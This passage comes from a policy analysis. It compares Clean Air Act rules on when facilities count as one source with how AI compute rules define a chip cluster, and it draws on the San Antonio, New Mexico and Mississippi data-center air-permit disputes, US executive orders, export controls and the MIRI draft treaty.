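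Industry groups challenged this approach in the case that also ended EPA's requirement that limits be federally enforceable. The National Mining Association wanted EPA to add up emissions only within a two-digit code, and General Electric wanted it to use the narrower categories for which EPA writes its standards. General Electric objected that minor facilities would face strict rules because of the facilities beside them. EPA answered that splitting a site by code would be "an artificial division of sources that, in reality, all contribute to public exposure".

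The D.C. Circuit sided with EPA in July 1995, finding that the wording of section 112 nearly compelled EPA's reading. The mining association's best evidence was the House committee's report. In its passage on ozone, the committee said it understood similar wording there and "elsewhere in the bill" to mean sources with the same two-digit code. But in its passage on hazardous pollutants, it counted all emissions "within a plant boundary". The Senate committee wanted to stop companies from avoiding control by dividing one site into separate product lines or units. The judges also saw no reason for programs with different objectives to share a definition.

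EPA's argument about exposure applies to nitrogen oxides as well as to the solvent, because people who live beside the site would breathe both pollutants from both operations. Yet EPA still separates the operations by industry for nitrogen oxides. The text and history of the Act give a stronger justification for treating the programs differently.

In the hazardous air pollutant program, General Electric's categories still affect what each unit must do once the regulator has decided that the site is major. EPA writes separate standards for different kinds of equipment, so the paint and boat operations could have different duties even though their emissions count toward one total.

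Congress made an exception for oil and gas in Section 112, which forbids regulators to add a well's emissions to those of other wells when deciding whether a source is major, even if the wells are side by side and have one owner. The same rule applies to pipeline compressor and pump stations. Like the industrial code, the exception depends on the kind of activity, but an operator would find it hard to pass off a well as something else because it is a physical object.

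A state might have trouble dropping the industrial requirement from its ordinary permits. eCFR's *Permit requirements*, the federal rule for state programs in areas with bad air, requires a state that departs from the standard definition to show that its own is at least as stringent "in all respects". Dropping the requirement would make the program stricter by bringing more sites up to the threshold. But it could also make the program looser, because larger sources would give owners more opportunities to offset an increase in one unit's emissions with a cut in another's.

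### Classes of compute

A compute rule that copied the SIC requirement would separate few data centers from one another. Data processing belongs to major group 73, business services, together with advertising agencies and pest control. A data center that trains AI models would have the same two-digit code as one that processes payrolls. The requirement might even separate data centers with identical chips. A carmaker's data center that mainly served its car factories could take the factories' code as a support facility, while a cloud company's stayed in group 73.

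The authors of a compute rule would need classes of their own, and the obvious ones are based on what the chips are doing. These classes differ in how easily their chips can switch to training a large model:

| Use | What the chips do | Switching to training a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjust a model's internal values, exchanging results constantly | Already doing it |
| Serving users | Run a finished model to answer requests, often in small groups of chips | Possible within hours if the network joining the groups is fast enough |
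| Scientific computing | Simulate weather, molecules or materials | Possible on AI chips; much slower on the ordinary processors that some supercomputers use |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Repeat a calculation until the result meets a target | Impossible on specialized Bitcoin machines; possible on graphics chips that mine other currencies |

The argument for an industrial requirement is that it keeps the rule from covering computing unrelated to its purpose. Suppose again that the threshold is 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that a company uses 7,000 to train AI models and 5,000 in the next building for weather forecasts. If the rule separates the two uses, neither building is covered. If it doesn't, the buildings count together as a cluster of 12,000, and the forecasting building may need costly protection against the theft of AI models that it never holds. The House committee's concern about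 the power plant and the coal mine applies here too, since the two buildings may have little in common besides their owner.

The argument against grouping data centers by what they are used for is that companies could relabel their chips. A brewery can't quickly become a paper mill, so its industrial code is a fairly reliable guide to what it will do next year. The forecasting building could stop its simulations on Friday and join a training run on Saturday, provided it has suitable chips and a fast connection. The company could report 7,000 and 5,000 chips separately one month and train on all 12,000 the next. A regulator would have to watch the workloads continuously to catch this.

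Even an honest company would have trouble labeling some of its work. In reinforcement learning, now a common stage of training, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model toward the answers that scored well. Producing the answers involves the same kind of computation as serving users, though its purpose is training. If 3,000 chips only produce answers for 8,000 chips that update the model, classifying the chips by the computation they perform would separate the two groups, and neither would reach the threshold.

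A support-facility rule would fix that case by putting the 3,000 chips in the same class as the 8,000 they serve, for a total of 11,000. It would also bring back the problem of shares. The chips' work could change much faster than a steam plant's customers do. They might produce answers for training at night and serve paying customers during the day, so whether they mainly supported training could depend on which week the regulator checked.

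Switching chips from serving users to training can take longer than it seems. Chips that serve users often work in small groups with slow links between them, and putting them all into one training run may require new cables and network switches. The company would also have to turn customers away and lose revenue. That loss is a weaker safeguard against switching than the slow links, because a company might accept it for a few weeks to finish an important model.

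A regulator could instead classify chips by what they can do, as air law does with potential to emit. Chips that could join a training run would count toward the total even when used for other work. The forecasting company could still keep its two buildings separate by accepting an enforceable limit, such as a slow link between them or a ban on training in the second building. The slow link would be better because an inspector can check it more easily than a training ban.

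The hazardous-pollutant program suggests how to spare unrelated computing without this kind of separation. The regulator could count all the chips to decide whether a company is covered, then set duties by use. The weather forecasters would then report their chips but not have to test models they don't train. For machines that can't train AI models, an exemption like the one for oil wells would work better than a class based on use. Specialized Bitcoin machines would clearly qualify because their design fixes what they can compute. Graphics chips mining another currency should not, since their owner could use them for AI the next day.

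## Air-permit disputes over AI data centers and their power plants

Developers of AI data centers often build gas-fired power plants to supply them, in some cases because the local utility can't provide a connection. At least 74 such plants were under construction in the United States in July 2026, according to *Environmental Groups Take Legal Action Against Illegal Data Center and Power Plant*, a press release from the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group that sues polluters. The agencies that issue air permits must decide whether to count each plant and the data center it serves as a single source. Disputes in Texas and New Mexico involve whether the two are under common control, while one in Mississippi is about whether turbines on trailers count as stationary sources.

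### The San Antonio campuses

Vantage Data Centers began building two campuses on the west side of San Antonio in December 2023, one on Omicron Drive and one on Rogers Road. It first planned 32 and 48 megawatts of computing equipment, connected to the public grid, with backup diesel generators. According to the notice that Sierra Club and Public Citizen sent in July 2026, Vantage then found that it could not connect to the utility. It formed what it called a partnership with VoltaGrid, a Houston power company, to run both campuses on gas engines. The two gas plants total 423 megawatts, and the campuses together have 151 diesel generators, according to Texas Public Radio's *Environmental groups threaten Clean Air Act lawsuit over San Antonio data centers* (2026).

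The state regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), approved all this equipment under four minor-source permits. At each campus, Vantage holds one for the diesel generators and VoltaGrid holds another for the gas engines. These are standardized permits, which the state writes for a whole class of equipment and companies register to use. The plaintiffs say the public had no chance to comment on any of the four.

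The table lists each permit's annual limit on nitrogen oxides beside the amount the plaintiffs allege the equipment could emit.

| Equipment | Permit limit (tons a year) | Plaintiffs' estimate (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Omicron Drive, 86 diesel generators | 99.8 | 2,017.5 |
| Omicron Drive, 80 gas engines | 49.97 | 1,429.6 |
| Omicron Drive, together | 149.77 | 3,447.1 |
| Rogers Road, 65 diesel generators | 99.5 | 1,524.9 |
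| Rogers Road, 36 gas engines | 38.72 | 643.3 |
| Rogers Road, together | 138.22 | 2,168.2 |

Three of the four limits are just under a legal threshold. EPA reclassified San Antonio's ozone problem as "serious" on July 22, 2024, which cut the threshold for nitrogen oxides from 100 tons to 50. The plaintiffs apply the 50-ton threshold because VoltaGrid got both of its permits after that date. They expect the companies to argue that the threshold depends on when construction of the data centers began, which would make it 100 tons.

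Based on the emission figures in the permits, the effect of a single-source determination depends on the major-source threshold. At 100 tons, neither the diesel generators nor the gas plant on the Omicron Drive campus is a major source alone, but the two are if counted together. At 50 tons, the diesel generators are a major source by themselves, and the determination affects only whether the gas plant, which is 0.03 tons below the threshold, is included with them. The same is true at Rogers Road.

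### The three-part test in San Antonio

The plaintiffs claim that each campus is one source. They do not ask a court to combine the two campuses, and they do not need to, since they calculate that each is far over the threshold on its own. Press coverage often adds the two campuses' emissions together, for a total of about 5,600 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

Location is the easiest part of their case. Each gas plant stands on the same campus as the data center it supplies, so the two would count as contiguous or adjacent under both the functional test in EPA's older letters and the physical proximity test in its 2019 guidance.

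Power plants and data centers fall in different industrial groupings (two-digit codes 49 and 73), so the plaintiffs rely on the support-facility doctrine. They argue that the gas plants exist only to supply the campuses and therefore take the data centers' code. Each plant has one customer, which avoids the problem of classifying a plant that serves several. TCEQ's hearing notice, *2026-08-17 Vantage Data Centers TX11, LLC* (2026), describes the Omicron Drive operation as data processing and hosting, which is at least consistent with treating computing as the site's main activity.

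A power plant's isolation from the public grid can help a developer under one air rule and hurt it under another. The law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* describes an EPA memorandum of July 16, 2026, that excludes power plants with no grid connection from the agency's acid rain program. The memorandum's only example is a gas plant of about 500 megawatts beside a data center. The firm points out that the memorandum leaves the permit rules for new sources unchanged. But a plant that can't sell power to anyone else is also a clear case of a support facility, so a developer that claims the exemption has conceded much of the argument over whether the plant and the data center share an industrial grouping.

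Control is the hardest part for the plaintiffs to prove. Vantage's subsidiaries own the land and operate the data centers, while VoltaGrid owns the power plants, as Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen acknowledged in Texas Public Radio's *Environmental groups threaten lawsuit over West Side San Antonio data centers* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the partnership is itself a "person" under the Clean Air Act, and that the partnership, Vantage, VoltaGrid or some combination of them controls each campus. Much of their public evidence is Vantage's announcement of a partnership with VoltaGrid to deploy more than a gigawatt of power. That announcement is weak evidence of control, because companies often call an ordinary supply contract a partnership.

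The answer depends on which of EPA's approaches a court finds persuasive. If the companies formed a real partnership with equal votes, Reich's 1980 reasoning about the TEX-USS plant would support the plaintiffs. Under the 1995 presumption, VoltaGrid's presence on Vantage's land would be enough to make the companies explain why they were separate. Under the 2018 Meadowbrook test, the plaintiffs would have to show that one company can dictate the other's decisions about emissions.

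The two companies' operations affect each other's emissions. When the gas engines stop, Vantage must burn diesel or let its customers' machines lose power, so outages at VoltaGrid's plant largely determine when Vantage's generators run. That resembles the landfill that depends on its neighbor to take its gas, though Vantage could legally shut down instead of running its generators. I doubt this is enough under the 2018 test. The contracts would be better evidence, especially any terms on who decides to add engines, who chooses the pollution controls, and whether Vantage can take over a plant that fails. The plaintiffs could demand those contracts in the lawsuit. The 2018 letter doesn't bind Texas, which runs its own approved program.

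Two outside lawyers told Inside Climate News that the companies' approach looked weak (*Environmental Groups Contest Texas Data Centers' Air Pollution*). Wayne D'Angelo of Kelley Drye & Warren said of treating the units separately to stay under the threshold that "the short answer is they can't". But he was describing several generators at one facility, which is a simpler case than equipment divided between two companies. WilmerHale calls the question "novel", which is true for data centers, but EPA was already considering it for power plants at a brewery and a food factory in the 1990s.

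### Enforceable operating limits

The plaintiffs can also win without the three-part test. They claim that each of the four parts (the diesel generators and the gas plant at each campus) is a major source of ozone-forming pollution on its own, because the permit limits aren't binding in practice. They say the permits don't require pollution controls, cap operating hours, or require enough monitoring to show whether the companies stay within the annual tonnage limits.

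A plant that stays below the threshold only because it has accepted a limit is called a synthetic minor source. EPA has advised since 1989 that an annual cap in tons is generally not enough on its own, because an inspector can't easily tell during the year whether a plant will exceed it. The limit should instead restrict something an inspector can check, such as hours of operation or fuel burned, over a short period, usually no more than a month.

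The plaintiffs ignore the 99.8-ton cap on the diesel generators at Omicron Drive. They assume that each generator could run 876 hours a year, the 10% of the time that Texas's standardized permit allows, and get a total of 2,017.5 tons. With EPA's default of 500 hours for emergency generators, the total would be about 1,150 tons, still far above the cap. To stay under 99.8 tons at the plaintiffs' emission rate, the 86 generators could run for an average of only about 43 hours each. Compliance would be easy to check if the permit limited each generator to 43 hours a year and required an hour meter on each one.

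Limits on gas engines are harder to write because the engines run all year. The plaintiffs' estimate for Omicron Drive assumes the engines run nonstop without pollution controls. The companies would have to cut the estimated emissions by about 96.5 percent to meet the 49.97-ton limit, which they could hardly do without equipment that cleans the exhaust. An enforceable permit would therefore need to require that equipment and continuous measurement of the treated exhaust. If VoltaGrid has installed such controls, its actual emissions may be close to the limit, but the plaintiffs' legal argument would still hold if nothing requires the company to keep them running.

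VoltaGrid applied in June 2026 to revise its Omicron Drive permit. It asked for larger engines, two diesel generators to restart the plant after a shutdown, and engine operating limits to keep nitrogen oxide emissions within 50 tons. The plaintiffs say that the original application contained no such limits and that the proposed ones are still too weak. TCEQ had not approved the revision by July 21.

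Another of the plaintiffs' arguments requires no assumption about operating hours. The Omicron Drive permit lists the gas plant's potential emissions as 24.29 tons of volatile organic compounds and 31.54 tons of formaldehyde. Formaldehyde is itself a volatile organic compound, so the first figure should be at least as large as the second. The plaintiffs trace the error to the engine manufacturer's figures, which left formaldehyde out. Adding it back gives 55.83 tons at Omicron Drive and, from the equivalent figures, 56.14 tons at Rogers Road. By VoltaGrid's own numbers, each plant alone therefore exceeds the 50-ton threshold. I think this is the plaintiffs' strongest argument, because it doesn't depend on common control or on whether the caps are enforceable.

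The carbon monoxide claims are weaker. The two Omicron Drive permits together allow 237.76 tons, below the 250-ton threshold, so the campus would be a minor source even if counted as a single source, unless the court rejects the permit limits. The plaintiffs estimate that the Rogers Road gas plant could emit only 86.41 tons, so it could exceed the threshold only if counted with the diesel generators.

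The plaintiffs also allege that Vantage used the Rogers Road generators as the data center's main power supply before the gas plant was ready, which the permit forbids. They infer this because Vantage reported about 22 tons of nitrogen oxides there in 2025 and testified in May 2026 that the data center was operating, while VoltaGrid told the state that its plant had not run in 2025. At the emission rate the plaintiffs use, 22 tons corresponds to about 820 hours of one generator at full power, or roughly 13 hours for each of the 65 generators. That could be a short period of primary use or just testing and ordinary outages, and the generators' run logs would show which.

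### The San Antonio lawsuit

Vantage hasn't publicly answered the claims in detail. It told Inside Climate News that it had worked closely with regulators and was committed to complying with the law. VoltaGrid did not respond. TCEQ had earlier told Floodlight, a newsroom that found minor-source permits at dozens of Texas data centers, that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules.

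The plaintiffs filed suit in federal court on September 21 (Environmental Integrity Project, *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio*, 2026). They had warned that each violation carries a penalty of up to $124,426 a day. A single violation continuing since construction began in December 2023 could therefore carry a penalty of about $125 million, though courts rarely impose the maximum. In early November the plaintiffs asked the court to pause construction of the power plants and diesel generators (Monterose, 2026). Two weeks later the developers argued that the lawsuit was unconstitutional because private groups were exercising power that belongs to the executive branch (Mehta, *Data Center Cos. Challenge Constitutionality Of Citizen Suits*, 2026). News coverage up to that point reported no ruling on whether a campus is one source.

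In a related complaint, the Southern Environmental Law Center's letter *Request for Enforcement Action* (2026) asks Georgia to act against VoltaGrid for starting a 90-megawatt plant in Covington without air permits. The plant is next to a data center belonging to another company, Serverfarm, so Georgia may also have to decide who controls each facility.

### Building in phases

A developer can also split a project into phases. Under the federal rules, an addition to a minor source needs a major-source construction permit only if the addition would reach the threshold by itself. In an area with clean air, a company could build a plant with potential emissions of 240 tons and later add another 240. Neither phase reaches the 250-ton threshold, but the finished site can emit 480 tons. The company can do this only once, because the site is then a major source, and any further addition that raises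 nitrogen oxide emissions by 40 tons or more generally needs a full review.

EPA's project-aggregation policy limits this method. EPA adopted the policy in January 2009, suspended it within weeks to reconsider it, and reaffirmed it in November 2018. Under the policy, regulators add up the emissions of separate changes if the changes are "substantially related", meaning that they have a clear technical or economic connection. Happening at about the same time is not enough. Regulators presume that changes three or more years apart are separate projects, but evidence of a connection can rebut this. States with their own approved programs do not have to adopt the policy.

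Regulators thus consider functional links when they decide what counts as one project, even though EPA stopped using those links to decide whether properties are adjacent. They use single-source determinations to decide which units belong to the same plant, and project aggregation to decide which changes to that plant to review together. A developer whose units are ruled a single source could therefore still have changes to them reviewed separately.

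Omicron Drive shows how this might happen. Vantage registered 22 diesel generators in February 2024, VoltaGrid got its permit for 80 gas engines in October 2024, and Vantage added 64 more diesel generators in May 2025. Even if the whole campus is one source, the companies could argue that the gas plant was an addition to an existing minor source and that its 49.97 tons fell below 50. They could also argue that the gas plant was not part of the original project, because Vantage expected to use the public grid when it began construction.

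The plaintiffs would have two answers. First, the later generators seem to have been part of the same expansion as the gas engines. The 86 diesel generators have a combined capacity of about 259 megawatts, nearly enough to back up the engines' roughly 265. If the 99.8-ton cap is divided evenly among all the generators, the 64 later ones account for about 74 tons, and together with the gas engines they could emit about 124 tons. Second, the first 22 generators may already have made the site a major source when the threshold fell to 50 tons in July 2024. At the plaintiffs' rate, those 22 could emit about 516 tons. In an area with a "serious" ozone problem, adding 25 tons to an existing major source can trigger review.

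Sierra Club and Public Citizen complain of a "piecemeal approach" to permitting but do not cite the 2009 policy, which they may have to address if the companies rely on the sequence of permits. Data centers suit phased construction because each building can open and earn money before the next is built. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* shows one Vantage building operating in San Antonio with 32 megawatts of computing equipment, equal to about 39,000 H100s. It is probably the first building at Omicron Drive, where the gas engines could supply about eight times as much power.

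### Project Jupiter in New Mexico

In New Mexico, the dispute was over dividing one campus's power supply between two plants. The developers of Project Jupiter, the Santa Teresa campus where Oracle plans to run chips for OpenAI, originally proposed two microgrids (private power networks) with separate air permits. One could emit 248.9 tons a year and the other 249.97, both just under the 250-ton threshold for a major source.

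The second plant's limit would have been 0.03 tons a year below the threshold. That margin is 60 pounds, about what the plant would emit in one hour if it ran continuously at its limit. The two plants' limits total 498.87 tons, almost twice the threshold. Critics saw the division as a way around the major-source rules. The figures show that somebody designed the permits with the threshold in mind, but that alone is not evasion, since any synthetic minor source has a limit below the threshold. The issue is whether the developers were entitled to a separate allowance for each plant.

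Under the three-part test, it looks difficult to argue that the two microgrids are separate sources. Both would generate electricity, so they would share an industrial code. They would serve one campus, so they would probably be close enough to count as adjacent. The developers might say that each microgrid could run without the other. Under the 2019 guidance, that would not make neighboring sites separate sources, but New Mexico runs its own approved program and could still consider it.

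The remaining test is common control. If one company ran both microgrids, they would be one source. If two subsidiaries of one parent ran them, EPA would probably reach the same result, but the developers could cite the Pennsylvania court that refused to treat ownership as enough. If the operators were unrelated, the question would be whether the campus owner could dictate decisions at both plants. Each microgrid could also count as a support facility for the data center. If so, and if one company controlled all three, the two plants would be part of the same source even if no cable connected them.

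In April 2026 the developers replaced the plan with a single microgrid powered by fuel cells. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit much less nitrogen oxide. With only one microgrid, the state no longer has to decide whether two count as one source. It would have to consider the plant's potential to emit, along with that of any backup generators under the same control. The developers could have kept both gas plants and applied for a major-source permit, but that would have meant a longer review and stricter controls.

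### xAI's power plant in Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its Colossus 2 data center. The data center is in the Whitehaven area of Memphis, Tennessee, according to the court opinion described in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* puts the power plant about a mile away across the state line, but Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* places the data center in Southaven.

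The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 for building and running the plant without air permits. It had warned the company in February in its *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026). The reported arguments do not include a claim that the plant and the data center are one source, and the NAACP has little reason to make one. It estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and a later estimate for the expanded plant is more than 5,000 tons. Either amount would make the plant a major source without counting the data center's emissions.

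If the plant were smaller, it would be hard to decide whether the two sites are "adjacent". One company owns both, and the turbines clearly support the data center. Under the functional reading, the power supply would probably make them one source, much as a railroad linked the two General Motors plants a mile apart. Under the 2019 guidance, a mile might or might not be close enough, and the supply line would not count.

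*Summit Petroleum* rules out the functional reading in Tennessee but not in Mississippi, so Mississippi could in principle count the two sites as one source while Tennessee counted them as two. Neither state can issue a permit for equipment in the other.

The dispute before the court is about an earlier step, whether the turbines count as stationary sources at all. The single-source test adds up emissions only from stationary sources, so mobile sources don't count toward the total. xAI's turbines sit on trailers, and in July 2025 Mississippi's environmental department told the company that it understood them to be "mobile" and "temporary". The department let them run without air permits for up to 12 months. It later gave some of them five more months because the permanent turbines, which have permits, were late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to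 dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). By then the plant had 69 turbines.

US District Judge Debra Brown rejected the exemption on October 30, 2026, holding that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air plan, and refused to dismiss the case. She did not decide whether xAI had broken the law, and the NAACP's request for an order against the company was still pending. If the turbines had counted as mobile sources, a company could have put a power plant of any size on trailers and kept its emissions out of a single-source determination, whatever the regulator decided about control or distance.

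Brown also rejected the constitutional argument that the San Antonio developers later made. She wrote that citizens suing under the Clean Air Act do so in their own name to redress harm to themselves, so they do not exercise the government's executive power. On October 19 she had already refused to let the Justice Department end the suit, though she allowed it to join. Her rulings do not bind the Texas court, but appeals from both courts go to the Fifth Circuit, and Arnold & Porter's *Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026) describes the two decisions as setting up an appeal. If the Fifth Circuit sided with the developers, private groups in the states it covers could no longer bring such cases. Unless federal officials intervened, single-source questions would then stay with state agencies such as TCEQ, which issued four minor-source permits for the San Antonio campuses,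 and Mississippi's, which required none for the trailers.

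## How compute rules decide what is one cluster

Air regulators have to fit AI data centers into a definition from 1980, but writers of compute rules can choose their own. Since 2022 they have defined a cluster in several ways, none of which uses the Clean Air Act's three-part test. Some definitions treat machines as one cluster if they are in the same place. Others depend on a fast network between the machines, a common owner or a shared task. Other rules don't need to define a cluster because they count the operations in a training run instead of the machines that perform them.

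### The US order of 2023 and the Commerce proposal

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make companies report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the order covered machines that were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" (100 billion bits per second), and together had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

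That capacity is about 100,000 H100s if the chips work on 16-bit numbers. But the order did not specify a number format, and an H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. If the theoretical maximum means the 8-bit speed, about 50,000 H100s are enough.

"Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three count together even without a cable between A and C. EPA refused to allow such chains for oil wells, but they make more sense in a computer network, since data can travel from A to C through B. The order limited each chain to a single data center but did not define the term, so a campus of eight buildings might have counted as one data center or as eight.

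In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register 2024). It would have covered machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. The proposal dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. Commerce did not explain the omission, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) compared the two cluster thresholds but noted only the higher link speed.

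Raising the link speed to 300 Gbit/s excludes clusters with 200 Gbit/s links, which the order covered. This would matter mainly for older installations, since links of 400 Gbit/s or more are standard in modern data centers, according to Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Dropping the co-location requirement, however, brings in more clusters. Suppose a company has 40,000 H100s at each of three campuses, joined by links above 300 Gbit/s. The order would have counted these as three clusters, each below the threshold in either number format, while the proposal would count them as one cluster of 120,000, above the threshold in both.

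The company could still have disputed this. "Data center networking" might mean a type of equipment, or it might mean the network inside a data center, which would make co-location a requirement again. In the preamble, Commerce wrote only "networking of over 300 Gbit/s", which favors the wider, equipment reading. But the regulation kept the words "data center", and after *Kisor* a judge would examine the text closely before deferring to the agency.

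The chain rule could also count machines as one cluster when they can hardly work together. Read literally, it would treat a single 400 Gbit/s line between two campuses of 40,000 chips each as connecting every machine at one to every machine at the other. Shared equally, the line would give each chip at a campus 10 Mbit/s, less than many home internet connections.

Commerce also left open what happens when linked campuses have different owners. The duty would have fallen on any US person who acquires, develops or comes into possession of a cluster. If two unrelated companies each own one of two linked campuses, neither possesses the whole cluster. An air regulator would apply the common control test, but the proposal has no equivalent.

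Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. Those companies would have reported every quarter, including on their plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce finalized the rule.

### A volume of 41,600 cubic feet

Export controls define a supercomputer partly by the physical space it occupies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, defines one as a computing "system" with a capacity of at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁵ FLOP/s each) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, "within a 41,600 ft3 or smaller envelope". The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended the controls to transactions involving items for supercomputers, so the definition helps determine which transactions the rule covers.

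The volume corresponds to 400 racks, each 4 feet by 4 feet and 6.5 feet tall, covering 6,400 square feet of floor. The envelope may also include the empty space between racks and "adjacent floors" of a building, where "adjacent" plainly means next to.

This effectively limits density. A system that fills a much larger hall still qualifies if some part of it no bigger than 41,600 cubic feet has the required capacity. About 3,000 H100s reach either figure. An operator with 6,000 could fall outside the definition by spreading them evenly over more than 83,200 cubic feet. Floor space is cheap compared with chips, so the main cost would be the longer cables.

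The machines must also form a system, which the bureau defines as a combination of items that "operate together to perform a function". Two unconnected clusters in one hall are therefore not a single supercomputer, and neither are two connected clusters 20 miles apart. The quarter-mile rule for oil and gas likewise requires both a short distance and shared equipment.

The definition fits AI poorly because it measures speed on 64-bit and 32-bit numbers. Scientific simulations often need that precision, but developers train AI models mostly with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. A chip built only for AI may be slow at 64 bits, so a large training cluster can look much smaller under this definition than it is.

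### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty published in late 2025 by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers warn that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would also have to put every "covered chip cluster", defined as one with more computing capacity or more chip memory than 16 H100s, into a declared and monitored facility.

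Under the MIRI draft, chips belong to one networked cluster if they are "physically co-located", if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". The 2023 order required both co-location and fast links, so a company could fall outside its definition by avoiding either one, while under the draft it would have to avoid all three conditions.

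In one of the draft's examples, three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building count together as 24 H100s, even if no cable joins them. The definition doesn't require common control either. If three small firms each rented space for one server in the same building, the three servers could form a covered cluster even though no firm could use the others' chips. Under air law, the same three firms would have separate sources. The draft can do without common control because governments, not companies, must declare and monitor the chips. EPA's worry in the Meadowbrook letter, that a company would have to certify equipment it can't inspect, is therefore much less of a problem.

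The drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers. But the definition adds up the bandwidth between all the servers, so the total grows with the number of servers. A hundred servers connected at 300 Mbit/s each would have 30 Gbit/s in total. Read literally, the draft covers chips scattered across ordinary internet connections, which the drafters don't seem to have intended. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need more study.

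The last alternative, chips networked to work together, comes closest to EPA's functional reading of "adjacent". It has no distance limit or minimum link speed, so an inspector would have to find out what the machines do.

The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, or 16 chips with 80 gigabytes each. It covers sets of older chips that are slow but have plenty of memory. For example, 40 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100 chips are only about as fast as 13 H100s but have two and a half times the permitted memory. The drafters included a memory limit to make illicit training across many small sites harder.

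The drafters also addressed splitting. Governments may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to take a set below the limit, and no one may rotate small stockpiles among sites to defeat monitoring. This may be hard to enforce, since a firm with 15 H100s in each of ten offices could have put them there for its researchers' convenience. The ban on breaking up clusters also doesn't clearly cover a firm that bought its chips in small lots from the start. To detect those purchases, the drafters rely on governments' "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales.

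### Counting by company, country or megawatt

The Commerce Department issued a chip-allocation rule in January 2025 under which the boundary between data centers hardly mattered, because its limits applied to whole countries. Most countries could import only a set amount of advanced chips, roughly equal to 50,000 H100s over three years. Approved companies could install more, but those with the broadest approval could put no more than 7 percent of their total computing power in any one such country. Commerce withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

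A company could not enlarge its share under this rule by dividing its chips among 20 buildings, because regulators would add up everything it had in the country. Dividing them among subsidiaries might have worked, so the rule depended on tracing each company to its ultimate parent. The rule used something like the common-control part of the air-law test but replaced the location part with national borders.

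Public information makes it easier to trace AI chips to their owners than to their sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports Epoch AI's figures on the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, about 78 percent, to their owners, but located facilities housing only 15 percent. The search for facilities covered only large ones, so a wider search would find more, but a regulator who counts by owner starts with better records.

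President Trump's July 2025 order on federal permits for data centers (Federal Register, 2025) measures size in electricity. It defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation. That would power about 100,000 H100s at the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use, 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s. This is close to the number of H100s that would reach the 2023 order's threshold at 16-bit precision.

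The order is meant to speed up permits, so the incentive is reversed, and a developer with two neighboring 60-megawatt data centers would want them to count as one facility. Some applicants under air law have likewise asked for a wider boundary when it let them offset emissions. The order also lists the uses that count, so a bank's data center with the same load would not qualify unless it was dedicated to AI.

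### Near or connected

The table sorts the definitions by what makes separate machines count together and by which reading of "adjacent" each resembles.

| Definition | What makes machines count together | Size that matters | Closest reading of "adjacent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | One data center, with links above 100 Gbit/s | 10²⁰ operations per second | Near, with a connection also required |
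| Commerce proposal of 2024 (not final when the order ended) | Links above 300 Gbit/s | 10²⁰ operations per second | Connected |
| Export-control supercomputer | Operating together within 41,600 cubic feet | 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32 bits | Near, with a connection also required |
| Chip-allocation rule of January 2025 (withdrawn) | The same company or country | A quota | Neither |
| US order of July 2025 | One facility, with new load for AI | 100 megawatts | Near |
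| MIRI draft of 2025 | The same place, links above 25 Gbit/s in total, or a shared workload | 16 H100-equivalents | Either one is enough |

In its functional letters, EPA looked at what sites did for each other, while the Commerce proposal would have looked at how much data the network between them could carry. Two campuses with a fast link would count as one cluster even if they never shared a workload, much as a plant's potential to emit doesn't depend on how often it runs. An engineer can read the speed of a link from an equipment list, so this definition of "connected" avoids most of the subjective judgment that EPA feared in 1980. A company could still keep its campuses from counting as one cluster by installing links just below the 300 Gbit/s threshold.

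Inspectors can find a data center more easily than they can tell whether it is linked to another. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can usually pick out a data center of 10,000 H100-equivalents by its large cooling equipment. One program that classifies satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. An installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container that looks ordinary from the outside. Satellite images don't show whether two buildings share a fast link. The MIRI drafters would therefore require each government to list the connections between chips in a register and update it at least every 90 days.

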